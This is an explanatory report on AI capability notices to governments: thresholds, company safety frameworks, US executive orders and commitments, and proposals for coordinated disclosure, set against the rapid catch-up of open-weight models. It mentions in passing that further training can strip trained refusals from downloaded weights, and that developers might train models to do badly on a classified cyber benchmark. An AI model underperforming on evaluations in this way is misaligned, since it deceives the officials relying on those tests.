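# Can warning governments about dangerous AI capabilities work when open-weight models catch up?

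## What a capability notice is, and why open-weight models complicate it

A capability notice is a report from an AI developer to a government that one of its models has gained a dangerous ability, or is about to, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or coaching someone through making a biological weapon. Some developers have agreed to give notice so that officials can act while few people have access to the model. Other developers, including several leading Chinese companies, publish models that anyone can download, and these have been catching up within months. Governments then have to judge how useful an early warning is when an equally capable model may soon be available to everyone.

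### Weights, and why nobody can take them back

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying to train it again. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes a range of ways to give people access to models. With a closed model, people use an app or send requests from their own software, and the weights stay with the developer. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and change them. People often use the term "open source" loosely for these models, since most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and the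 code.

The difference matters because a developer who hosts a model keeps control of it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the developer can monitor use, limit requests, cut off users, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. (Safeguards are measures that stop people using a model for harm, such as trained refusals, filters and account bans.) The developer can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. Filters and bans run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded copy lacks them. The copy keeps its trained refusals, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a few steps of further training can often remove them. Their account is somewhat more credible because several of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes open-weight models.

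A developer also cannot recall a model's weights once it has released them. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think significantly hinders casual wrongdoers. A determined person will still find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. Microsoft's open letter in support of open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and many other companies also signed, concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

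Even after downloading the largest models, people need a lot of computing power and skill to run and retrain them, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But they add that one such group could remove the safeguards and post the result for everyone else. Openness also has benefits that a closed service cannot match, because researchers can study a model from the inside and people can run it on sensitive data without sending that data to anyone.

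### How a capability threshold works

The usual rule for when a developer should give notice is a capability threshold. This is a level of ability in a dangerous field, set in advance, at which a developer or government should act. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found such thresholds in most of them.

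OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research. Each field has a High level and a Critical level above it. For cyberattack, a model counts as High if it can remotely break into well-defended systems through flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about, or if it gives real help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

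The test is the least reliable part. Giving novices the model and seeing whether they could make and release a biological weapon would settle the matter, but nobody can run that experiment. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment explains that testers instead give the model easier tasks, such as answering hard questions in biology. A model that fails these is probably far from the danger threshold, but one that passes may or may not be near it. A careful developer therefore leaves a buffer and acts when the tests suggest that the threshold is close.

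For this reason, notices that a model has crossed a threshold tend to be uncertain. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) identified the model as Astra, then unreleased, and called the evidence preliminary. An official who receives such a notice must decide how much money and effort to commit before anyone is sure the model has those capabilities.

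The same score can also mean different things for open-weight and closed models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of when it makes sense to hold a model back, calls the capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule", because two equally capable models may call for different treatment. Testers can measure what a user can get past a closed model's safeguards, but they have to estimate what a skilled team could get out of an open-weight model after removing its safeguards and training it further. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

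### Notice, incident report, test and licence

A model can cross a threshold without any government hearing of it, because telling a government is an extra step beyond the developer's own response. For companies such as Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, Bengio and colleagues list those responses as tighter security, further review and a decision not to release the model.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) gives a detailed design for capability notices, based loosely on how security researchers report software flaws privately before making them public. A "finder", often the developer, reports the new ability to a "coordinator", preferably a government office. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can do something about the danger. This order is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before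 anyone else finds out.

A capability notice covers what a model could do, ideally before anyone has done it, whereas an incident report covers something that has already happened, such as a break-in by an AI agent.

In a government test before release, officials examine the model themselves, so they need not rely on the developer's word. The United States had a voluntary review of this kind by the summer of 2026, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). Licensing goes further, because a developer may not release the model without a licence. OpenAI told the US Senate in 2023 that it favoured licensing or registration for the most capable models.

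Legislators often combine these tools. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, describes a bill that would require testing before deployment and set up a separate, voluntary system for incident reports. Another bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes close to a licence. It would require the most powerful developers to submit their models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The choice of tool matters a good deal for open-weight models, because a licence lets a government stop a company under its jurisdiction from publishing weights, while a notice only lets it know what is coming.

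### An example

Suppose company A is partway through training a model in January when its tests show that the model can find and exploit flaws in power-grid software without human help. On 1 February, A tells the coordinator, which alerts the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA checks the result, then A and the government use the model to find and repair the flaws. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* sketches a very similar case, which is encouraging as far as it goes.

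Suppose A releases its model on 1 April as a closed service, with filters and checks on who is using it. On 1 October company B, which is based in another country and has no agreement with anyone, publishes the weights of a model that does equally well on the same tests. Soon afterwards somebody posts a version of B's model that refuses no requests.

The catch-up lag is the time from A's release to B's, which is six months in this example. For real models in 2026, an official of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggested a lag of five to seven months, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026), while Bengio and colleagues' report estimated a little under a year. The warning window is the time from A's notice to B's release. It lasts eight months here, longer than the lag because A gave notice two months before its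 release. If A had waited until 1 June to give notice, the lag would still be six months but the window would be only four. If A had never released its model, there would be no lag to measure, but there would still be a warning window.

So A can lengthen the window by reporting early, but B decides when it ends, and on 1 February nobody at A or in the government knows when that will be. The danger may also arrive before B has fully caught up, because an attacker might well prefer a slightly weaker model with no safeguards to a stronger one behind filters.

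Company B could also create some warning time by releasing its model in stages. Tse and colleagues write that when Z.AI released GLM-5.3, it had vetted security partners evaluate the model first, then widened access, and released the full weights last. But Z.AI chose to do this, and company B in the example chose differently.

### What notice is meant to achieve

Whether B's release makes A's notice pointless depends on what the notice was for.

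One aim is to stop the ability spreading. After A's report, a government could press the company to guard its weights against theft or delay its release, and could tighten export controls to make it harder for foreign developers to build an equivalent. Of these measures, only the export controls could affect B's model. Once B has published its weights, nobody can recall them, so the aim has permanently failed for that level of ability.

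Even without open-weight models, it would be hard to limit access to a dangerous capability for long. Helen Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly after the first model gets there. She estimates that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years.

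Another aim is to gain time for defence, which can include fixing software or getting companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* argues for this kind of work as a complement to controls on the models. B's release sets the deadline for it. According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, defenders can get ahead of attackers only if the attackers do not know about the ability or cannot get hold of a model that has it. Publishing the weights ends both conditions, so the outcome depends on how much the defenders finished beforehand.

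Notice can also inform later policy, and open-weight models undermine this aim the least. If A's closed model can attack a power grid today, a downloadable model will probably be able to do so before long, and a government that has been notified can plan its laws and budgets accordingly. The government gets no such warning if the first model to cross the threshold is open-weight and its developer tells nobody.

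People do not always say which aim they have in mind. Toner reports that many who argue for stopping the spread of dangerous models turn out, when pressed, to want something like a delay of a year or two, which means their aim is to gain time.

The question, then, is whether notice from some developers achieves any of these aims when others, who have promised nothing, will publish equal models after an unknown number of months. There are four main answers:

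- **Notice buys time.** Toner calls the gap between the most advanced models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society can prepare for what bad actors will soon be able to do.
- **Notice is futile once others publish equal models.** The cybersecurity writer Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, supplies the main premise, that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and governments should concentrate on tightening cybersecurity.
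- **Governments should leave open-weight releases free.** The signatories of the letter on Microsoft's site hold that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that early restrictions would drive innovation abroad.
- **The rules should bind every developer.** In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban on open-weight models but called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

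## What developers have agreed to tell governments

As of early December 2026, no US federal law or executive order requires an AI developer to tell the government that a model has crossed a capability threshold. The European Union and some American states bind developers by law, but US federal officials depend on what companies have agreed to do. One arrangement offers the government up to 30 days with a new model before anyone else outside the company gets it. The most recent, which executives of six companies signed at the White House in September, does not require the companies to notify the government.

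### The early commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The second point of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* covers dangerous capabilities, and in it companies promise to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments". This meant joining a forum that "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities and threats, and engaging with governments "as appropriate". The text sets no threshold or deadline and names no office to receive the information. A company could join a forum, tell the US government nothing about a particular model, and still have kept the commitment.

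The commitments make no exception for open-weight models. They also don't discourage companies from publishing weights, since the promise to protect weights from theft covers only "unreleased" ones.

President Biden went further in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which required companies that trained the largest models to report to the federal government on their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training, more than any known model had used at the time. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

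The amount of computing used to train a model is a crude guide to its danger, but it allows early notice. A company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until at least part of the training is done. However, the computing needed for any given ability keeps falling, so a developer that catches up with less computing can stay under the reporting threshold. The order applied equally to companies that publish weights and those that don't, though it could do little about a developer in China.

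President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* describes the revocation as a signal that the new administration wanted lighter regulation. No equally broad federal reporting requirement has replaced the one that ended.

Meanwhile, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies separately agreed to publish protocols for testing their models for severe risks and reducing those risks, and four more joined later, according to METR. The commitments also asked signatories, where appropriate, to give trusted parties, including their home governments, the details they could not publish. The signatories included at least one company that publishes strong open-weight models, the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.AI. But a company's home government may not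 be the one that most needs the warning. If Z.AI told Chinese officials about a dangerous model, it would have done what the commitments asked, even if US officials never learned of it.

None of the twelve companies whose policies METR compared in March 2025 was Chinese.

### Notice clauses in the companies' own frameworks

These policies are a natural place to promise governments notice, since the company that tests a model is usually the first to know what it can do. The clearest clause is in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April. The framework sets "Critical Capability Levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and AI research. If a model reaches one of these levels and "poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities", but only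 where sharing would help to make frontier AI safe. The information "may include" test results, relevant features of the model and plans for reducing the risk, subject to confidentiality. Google DeepMind (2025) announced almost the same clause fourteen months earlier, and Google kept the hedges when it updated the framework.

"Aim to" and "appropriate" give Google a lot of discretion, but "unmitigated" narrows the clause most. Suppose Google finds that a model can carry out serious cyberattacks, then adds filters and account checks that reduce the risk to a level it accepts. The risk is no longer unmitigated, so the clause gives Google no reason to tell anyone. A government would still want to know, because those safeguards apply only to the copy on Google's servers. If another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model six months later, officials will have lost six months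 they could have spent fixing software.

The clause is about the danger from Google's own model. Preparing for open-weight models requires a different trigger, based on whether the ability now exists at all.

Google's way of judging risk widens this gap. When it decides whether the remaining risk from a model is acceptable, it can consider what other public models can do. Google reasons that if similar models are available with few safeguards, releasing another one probably adds little risk. That may well be a good reason to release the model, but it also makes Google less likely to have to notify anyone once open-weight models have caught up.

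Google could use an earlier signal, its "alert thresholds", which it sets slightly below its critical levels to catch a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. After an alert, Google analyses the risk with internal and external experts and draws up a response plan. It may involve governments in its assessments "where appropriate", but an alert doesn't commit it to do so. The framework also lets Google set aside its recommended level of security for a model above a threshold if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The framework doesn't exempt such a model from the notice clause.

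The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no clause on notifying a government. Anthropic instead publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed. For a model it uses only internally, it publishes an analysis within 30 days of finding that the model poses much greater risks of sabotage or of automating research than earlier ones.

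All this is public, so officials see it no sooner than anyone else. If a new model is better at helping to make biological weapons, the policy requires the extra analysis only when Anthropic deploys the model to the public, which gives defenders no head start. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, which are the main focus of the US government's arrangements.

The policy contains one promise to inform officials. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, draft recommendations for detecting and responding to them, and share the results with policymakers. Those results could be more useful to a health agency than just the news that a model has reached a capability threshold, but Anthropic doesn't say when it would share them. The policy isn't a complete guide to what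 the company must report, because Anthropic covers its legal duties, including those under California's SB 53, in separate documents.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 because it no longer wanted to promise safeguards regardless of what its competitors did. If one company paused and the rest carried on, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument against one company holding back a model on its own, but a much weaker one against giving notice, which takes little time and gives rivals nothing if officials keep the information to themselves. A company might still worry that a government would respond with restrictions.

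The threshold passages that METR quoted from OpenAI and Meta in March 2025 describe what each company would do with its model. OpenAI would not deploy a model it still rated above "medium" risk after adding safeguards. Meta would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. METR also found accountability provisions in ten of the twelve policies, but these can consist of oversight by a company's own board, without involving a government.

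A company can tell a government more than its framework requires. In August 2026, OpenAI publicly announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Because the announcement was public, any official could act on it, but attackers and rival developers could also read it.

### Testing agreements and the June order

The US government also tests some models itself. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed to carry out "pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research". Officials said the partnerships built on Biden-era agreements, which the Trump administration had renegotiated (CGTN, 2026).

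Testing before deployment can reveal an ability that the developer missed or played down. But if CAISI first sees a model shortly before release, the warning comes later than if the developer had sent a notice partway through training. CAISI also learns nothing from the agreements about models from companies that haven't signed one.

The White House was already discussing a broader system. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order comes closer to a capability notice than anything else the federal government has set up since 2025. It gave agencies 60 days to develop two things.

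One was a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The other was a voluntary framework for developers. It works roughly like this:

1. A developer with a model in progress asks the government whether it meets the threshold.
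2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who will get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The first step is in effect a capability notice, and it can happen while the model is still being developed. The 30 days also end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. So the government and the partners could have a head start of well over a month over the public.

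The framework still depends on developers coming forward. The benchmark is classified, so a company may not know whether its model is above the line until it asks. "Up to" 30 days sets no minimum, so a company that offered two days would be within the terms. The order also rules out any reading that would create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Cooley points out in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) that the order doesn't address AI governance outside cybersecurity, so the ability to coach someone through making a pathogen would not trigger it.

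An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that industry figures and presidential advisers, including the investor David Sacks, lobbied against the draft. Sacks called the change to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases. He also said the order was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Anthropic's Mythos, and not for each new version of an existing model. That is his account of discussions with the White House, and the order itself lets the NSA set the threshold. If he is right, a series of small upgrades could add up to a large gain in ability without any of them prompting a review.

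The cut from 90 days to 30 may matter less than it seems, because the first developer's own release date doesn't directly affect the warning window. A 90-day period would lengthen the window if it made companies approach the government earlier, but wouldn't change it much if they approached at the same point and released their models two months later. The main exception is that a later release would delay distillation, in which rivals train their own models on the new model's outputs.

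The order also told the Treasury to form a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws, check them and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse resembles the arrangement of coordinator and defenders in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. The order separately directed CISA to help federal agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

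### Open-weight models and the unpublished framework

On 4 August, three days after the 60-day deadline, the administration decided to leave open-weight models out of the framework. The June order refers to "AI models" without excluding open-weight ones, and its ban on licensing protects the "publication" of models as well as their release and distribution.

A practical argument for the exemption is that the framework assumes a period when only the government and a few partners have the model, and a developer that publishes its weights all at once has no such period. But an American developer could choose to release its model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, and give the NSA access first.

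The decision probably changes little for Chinese developers, who were never likely to give the NSA early access to their models. It matters more for American companies that publish weights. One of them could now release a model above the NSA's threshold without any warning and without breaking even a voluntary understanding. This gap is odd because nobody can recall published weights, so a useful warning has to come before the release. The NSA can download a published model and run its benchmark on it, but by then attackers can download the model too.

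Outsiders can't easily judge how far the exemption reaches, because the White House has not published the framework. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release it, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that it "must be public" and that the government should develop it transparently. Senate Democrats had separately asked the White House to clarify how it was assessing models.

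There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret, because publishing it could show attackers which abilities worry the NSA most and could lead developers to train their models to do badly on it. There is less reason to hide the basic terms, such as which office a developer should contact and how early. Developers that aren't already taking part can't volunteer for a process whose terms they have never seen, and Congress can't tell whether participating companies are following those terms.

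### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September, after a meeting with technology executives, President Trump announced a one-page agreement that some accounts call the Joint Commitment and others the White House Accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives its full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.) Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the agreement. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

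The signatories agreed to four layers of control, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company will monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will assess it independently. An independent committee of the company's board will "oversee and receive reports from" the people doing this work.

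The Joint Commitment requires no reporting beyond that committee, so a company does not have to warn the government. It could discover that its model can attack a power grid, record the finding, have an auditor confirm it and inform its directors, all without telling the government. If a company did choose to give a warning, the commitment could make it more useful, because a finding checked by an outside auditor is more credible than a developer's own claim.

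The quoted terms don't mention open weights either. They apply to companies that are "training and deploying frontier models", which would include a signatory that publishes weights. But the promise to monitor models "during training and deployment" has little effect once people run a model on their own machines.

Enforcement is also weak. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

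The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomes the agreement, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public promise. Trump left the commission out when he listed agencies that could deal with bad actors. The commission could also hold companies only to what they had promised, and they haven't promised to tell the government anything. The Cato Institute's main complaint is that the document doesn't address the government's role, including when officials may intervene and with what powers. It also points out that a new company that hadn't signed would face no clear consequence for ignoring the standard. The same is true today of every foreign open-weight developer, since none has signed.

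On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which lists SpaceX as a signatory in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review the company's compliance. Officials can use such meetings with the companies to ask what they have found, but the announced terms don't oblige the companies to answer.

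In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees the agreement as a move from the June order's government scrutiny of models towards companies policing themselves. The order remains in place, however, and can operate alongside the agreement. The agreement also states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Its report is due around the start of February 2027, just after the companies' last deadline.

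| Instrument | Trigger | Recipient | Binding? | Open-weight models covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | None specified | Other companies and governments | No | Yes, if a signatory makes them |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023 to January 2025) | Computing used in training | Federal government | Yes, until revoked | Yes, but little reach abroad |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | None specified for telling governments | The public; home governments where appropriate | No | Yes, if a signatory makes them |
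| Google's framework (April 2026) | Critical level reached, with "unmitigated and material" risk | "Appropriate government authorities" | No | Yes, Google's own |
| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | Every three to six months, plus some new models | The public | No | Only Anthropic's own models |
| CAISI testing agreements (May 2026) | Testing before deployment | CAISI | No | No, unless the developer has an agreement |
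| June 2026 executive order | Cyber ability above a classified threshold | Federal government, including the NSA | No | No, since 4 August |
| Joint Commitment, or White House Accord (September 2026) | No duty of notice | The company's own board committee | No, only "morally" | Not mentioned |

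## The case that early notice buys time to prepare

None of the federal arrangements lets the US government stop a company from publishing weights. People who think notice buys time accept this because they expect dangerous abilities to spread whatever governments do. They treat a developer's report as a forecast of what anyone will soon be able to download, and they want officials to use the intervening months to prepare.

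The policy writer Dean Ball made the case for early notice in *New Sages Unrivalled* (April 2026), writing about Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic had limited the model to chosen partners, which Just Security describes as a way to give defenders a head start. Ball expected actors hostile to the United States to have the same abilities "within a year or two" and saw no regulatory scheme that would prevent it. He saw this as a reason to support California's SB 53, which requires leading developers to disclose their assessments of their models' cyber risks. As he reads the law, its premise is that nobody can stop these abilities from spreading, so people outside the companies need to know early what is coming.

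A commenter on Hyperdimensional, Ball's newsletter, agreed that the government needs to know but objected that public reports give companies a reason to play down the danger or avoid looking for it. Confidential notices would weaken that incentive, though a company that feared restrictions might still do the same.

### Why the biggest developers tend to get there first

The forecast works only if the companies that report usually reach a dangerous ability before those that don't. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why the biggest spenders will probably reach dangerous abilities first.

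How well a model performs for a given training budget depends on how much computing the money buys and how efficiently the algorithms use it. Both improve over time. AI chips have delivered twice as much computing per dollar about every two years, and in image recognition better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given accuracy about every nine months. Together, those rates would halve the cost of a given result roughly every six and a half months. Actual costs fell at close to that rate. Training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

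Falling costs let more people afford a given level of performance (the "access effect") and let a given budget buy a better model (the "performance effect"). Suppose only the largest company can afford to build a model with some dangerous ability this year. A mid-sized company will manage it later, and eventually an individual will. But by the time the mid-sized company does, the largest will have a stronger model, which defenders may be able to use against attackers who have the older ability.

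The leaders have also widened the gap by raising their spending faster than everyone else and keeping many of their best algorithms secret. The gap narrows if performance reaches a ceiling, because extra spending then gains the leaders very little.

Open-weight models can shorten the time to prepare. The simple version of the theory assumes that people can use only models they have trained themselves. But if the mid-sized company publishes its weights, the individual gets the ability that same day, possibly years before being able to afford the training. So the time to prepare runs out when the first company willing to publish catches up, however long everyone else would have taken. Pilz and colleagues describe the effect of publishing weights as "immediate, irreversible diffusion". They call the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible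 people the "critical period". They want governments to arrange for the biggest developers to share information so that society can use this period to prepare.

Officials might get a similar forecast from public test scores. In 2026 testimony, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cited researchers who had predicted a year earlier that the top score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87%. Leading models then scored about 80%, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. This weakens the case for notice somewhat, since anyone could have made the prediction. But a notice can supply details that a coding score doesn't show, such as which systems a model can break into, and specific abilities can appear abruptly even while general performance rises smoothly.

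### Preparing instead of preventing

Toner draws on the same fall in costs to argue that governments should prepare for dangerous models instead of trying to keep them from bad actors indefinitely. A rule that applies to the most advanced models at any given time covers a few companies with enormous computing clusters. Preventing misuse is harder, because the danger comes from a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help a novice hack the power grid, and more and more people can reach that level.

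She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could track the large stockpiles. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Enforcement would become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner's alternative is to make the most of the adaptation buffer. Unlike a warning window, the buffer can begin as soon as there is a clear forecast, even if no developer has given notice. In 2025 she thought it had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. Governments can lengthen the buffer by improving tests and forecasts so that it starts earlier, or by delaying open releases so that it ends later. Notice can contribute to better tests and forecasts, and Toner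 supports limited delays to open releases.

Much of the preparation she suggests doesn't involve AI. Governments could teach infrastructure operators about the attacks they are likely to face, plan how to recover from a major cyberattack, stockpile protective equipment and pay for antivirals that work against many viruses. She says she isn't an expert in either field and means these only as illustrations. Several of these measures would take years, so a government that waited for formal notice to start would probably be too late.

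### Who does what with a notice

Somebody has to turn a company's finding into work of this kind. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which draws on interviews with 66 experts, sets out how. ("Dual-use" here means that an ability poses a serious danger but may also help defenders.) The process has four steps:

1. The finder reports to the coordinator. A finder from outside the company, such as a government tester or an independent researcher, also tells the developer.
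2. The coordinator sends the report to the agency in charge of that type of danger.
3. The agency leads a working group of officials, companies and outside experts, which checks the finding and plans a response. If hundreds or thousands of people could die, the president and the National Security Council take over the coordination.
4. Defenders carry out the plan.

The coordinating office would be small, with about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a shorter memo on the same plan, compares the office's initial role to that of a fire alarm, which would be better at catching sudden jumps in capability than gradual gains. Several of the 66 experts therefore wanted closer monitoring eventually.

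A report would identify the model and its developer, give the results of every dangerous-capability test and describe the safeguards. It would also state the amount of computing power used in training, which could help officials estimate who else can afford to build an equivalent. It would leave out the architecture, training data and training techniques, because someone could steal these to build a competing model. That seems wise when open-weight developers are close behind, since a leak could leave governments less time to prepare.

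*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers describe current and planned training runs to the government, including the architecture, data and techniques. Three of the paper's ten authors worked on it at Google DeepMind. Officials could learn of a planned run months before any test result. It is less clear why defenders would need the technical details, since knowing how a company trained its model doesn't help anyone patch a hospital's network.

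In cybersecurity, their lists of what to report include evidence that a model can find flaws, turn them into working attacks, write malware or copy itself. In biology, they include how much the model adds to what people can already do without AI, which is what an official most needs to know.

Test results and descriptions of safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that share their own. This could give a company that publishes weights a reason to take part, because it might learn of a danger in models like its own before a release it can't undo. It is uncertain whether a foreign company would share its test results in exchange for such warnings. Kolt and colleagues expect even willing developers to worry about trade secrets, their reputations and lawsuits, and they suggest legal protection for those that report. They also warn that a duty to disclose test results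 could lead some companies to test less.

They leave open whether developers should report a fixed number of days before release or when a model crosses a capability threshold. Reporting at the threshold clearly buys more time, because a company may release its model late or never while its competitors keep developing theirs.

### Why a capability is not like a software flaw

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* borrows private reporting from the way security researchers handle software flaws. It also proposes adapting a system that CISA uses to rank flaws with labels such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act".

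A warning about an AI capability differs from a software flaw report in what has to be repaired. A program's maker can issue an update that removes a flaw from every copy that installs it. Nobody can do this for a capability, because even if company A trains its model to refuse to write attacks, company B's model will reach the same ability. Defenders instead have to repair everything a model might attack, such as grid software and hospital networks. One capability notice can therefore lead to thousands of ordinary flaw reports, each needing its own patch.

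If a patch is late, a researcher can agree to wait before publishing the details of a software vulnerability, but a foreign developer has no reason to delay releasing its weights until American utilities are ready.

Private reporting and patching may also be too slow. Aspen Digital argued in 2026 that fixing flaws weeks or months after disclosure cannot keep up with AI agents that can take thousands of actions in succession. If so, defenders need to do most of their patching before such agents are widely available, which makes early notice more valuable but also harder to use.

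### Two scenarios

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes two hypothetical cases, one in cybersecurity and one in biology. The cyber case starts like the earlier example of companies A and B. The developer and the agencies then use the model to get flaws in critical infrastructure patched. A year later, a hostile country attacks with an equally capable model of its own and achieves very little.

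This story is close to the best case for notice, because the ability is as useful for defence as for attack and the defenders have it first. But in the story the defenders have a full year, operators install the patches, and the only attacker is one that trained its own model. An open-weight release would give many attackers the ability at once, and some of them would go after small targets that no agency had yet protected.

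In the biology case, a company develops a new version of an AI tool that can design viruses. Only a small fraction of the designs from earlier versions worked in the laboratory, but the share has grown with each version. Academic researchers test the new version before release and find that it could speed up the development of biological weapons. It could also produce designs that DNA suppliers would miss, because they mostly screen for similarity to known pathogens.

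If the law requires it, the company reports the finding. Otherwise the researchers can go to the coordinator themselves. The defence or health department leads the response, and a government laboratory checks the result.

In the scenario, the tool's developer can still restrict who uses it, although the plan's summary calls it open-source. The worry is that others could build a similar tool, and perhaps publish it, within 6 to 12 months. So the case is about a controlled model that an open one could soon match.

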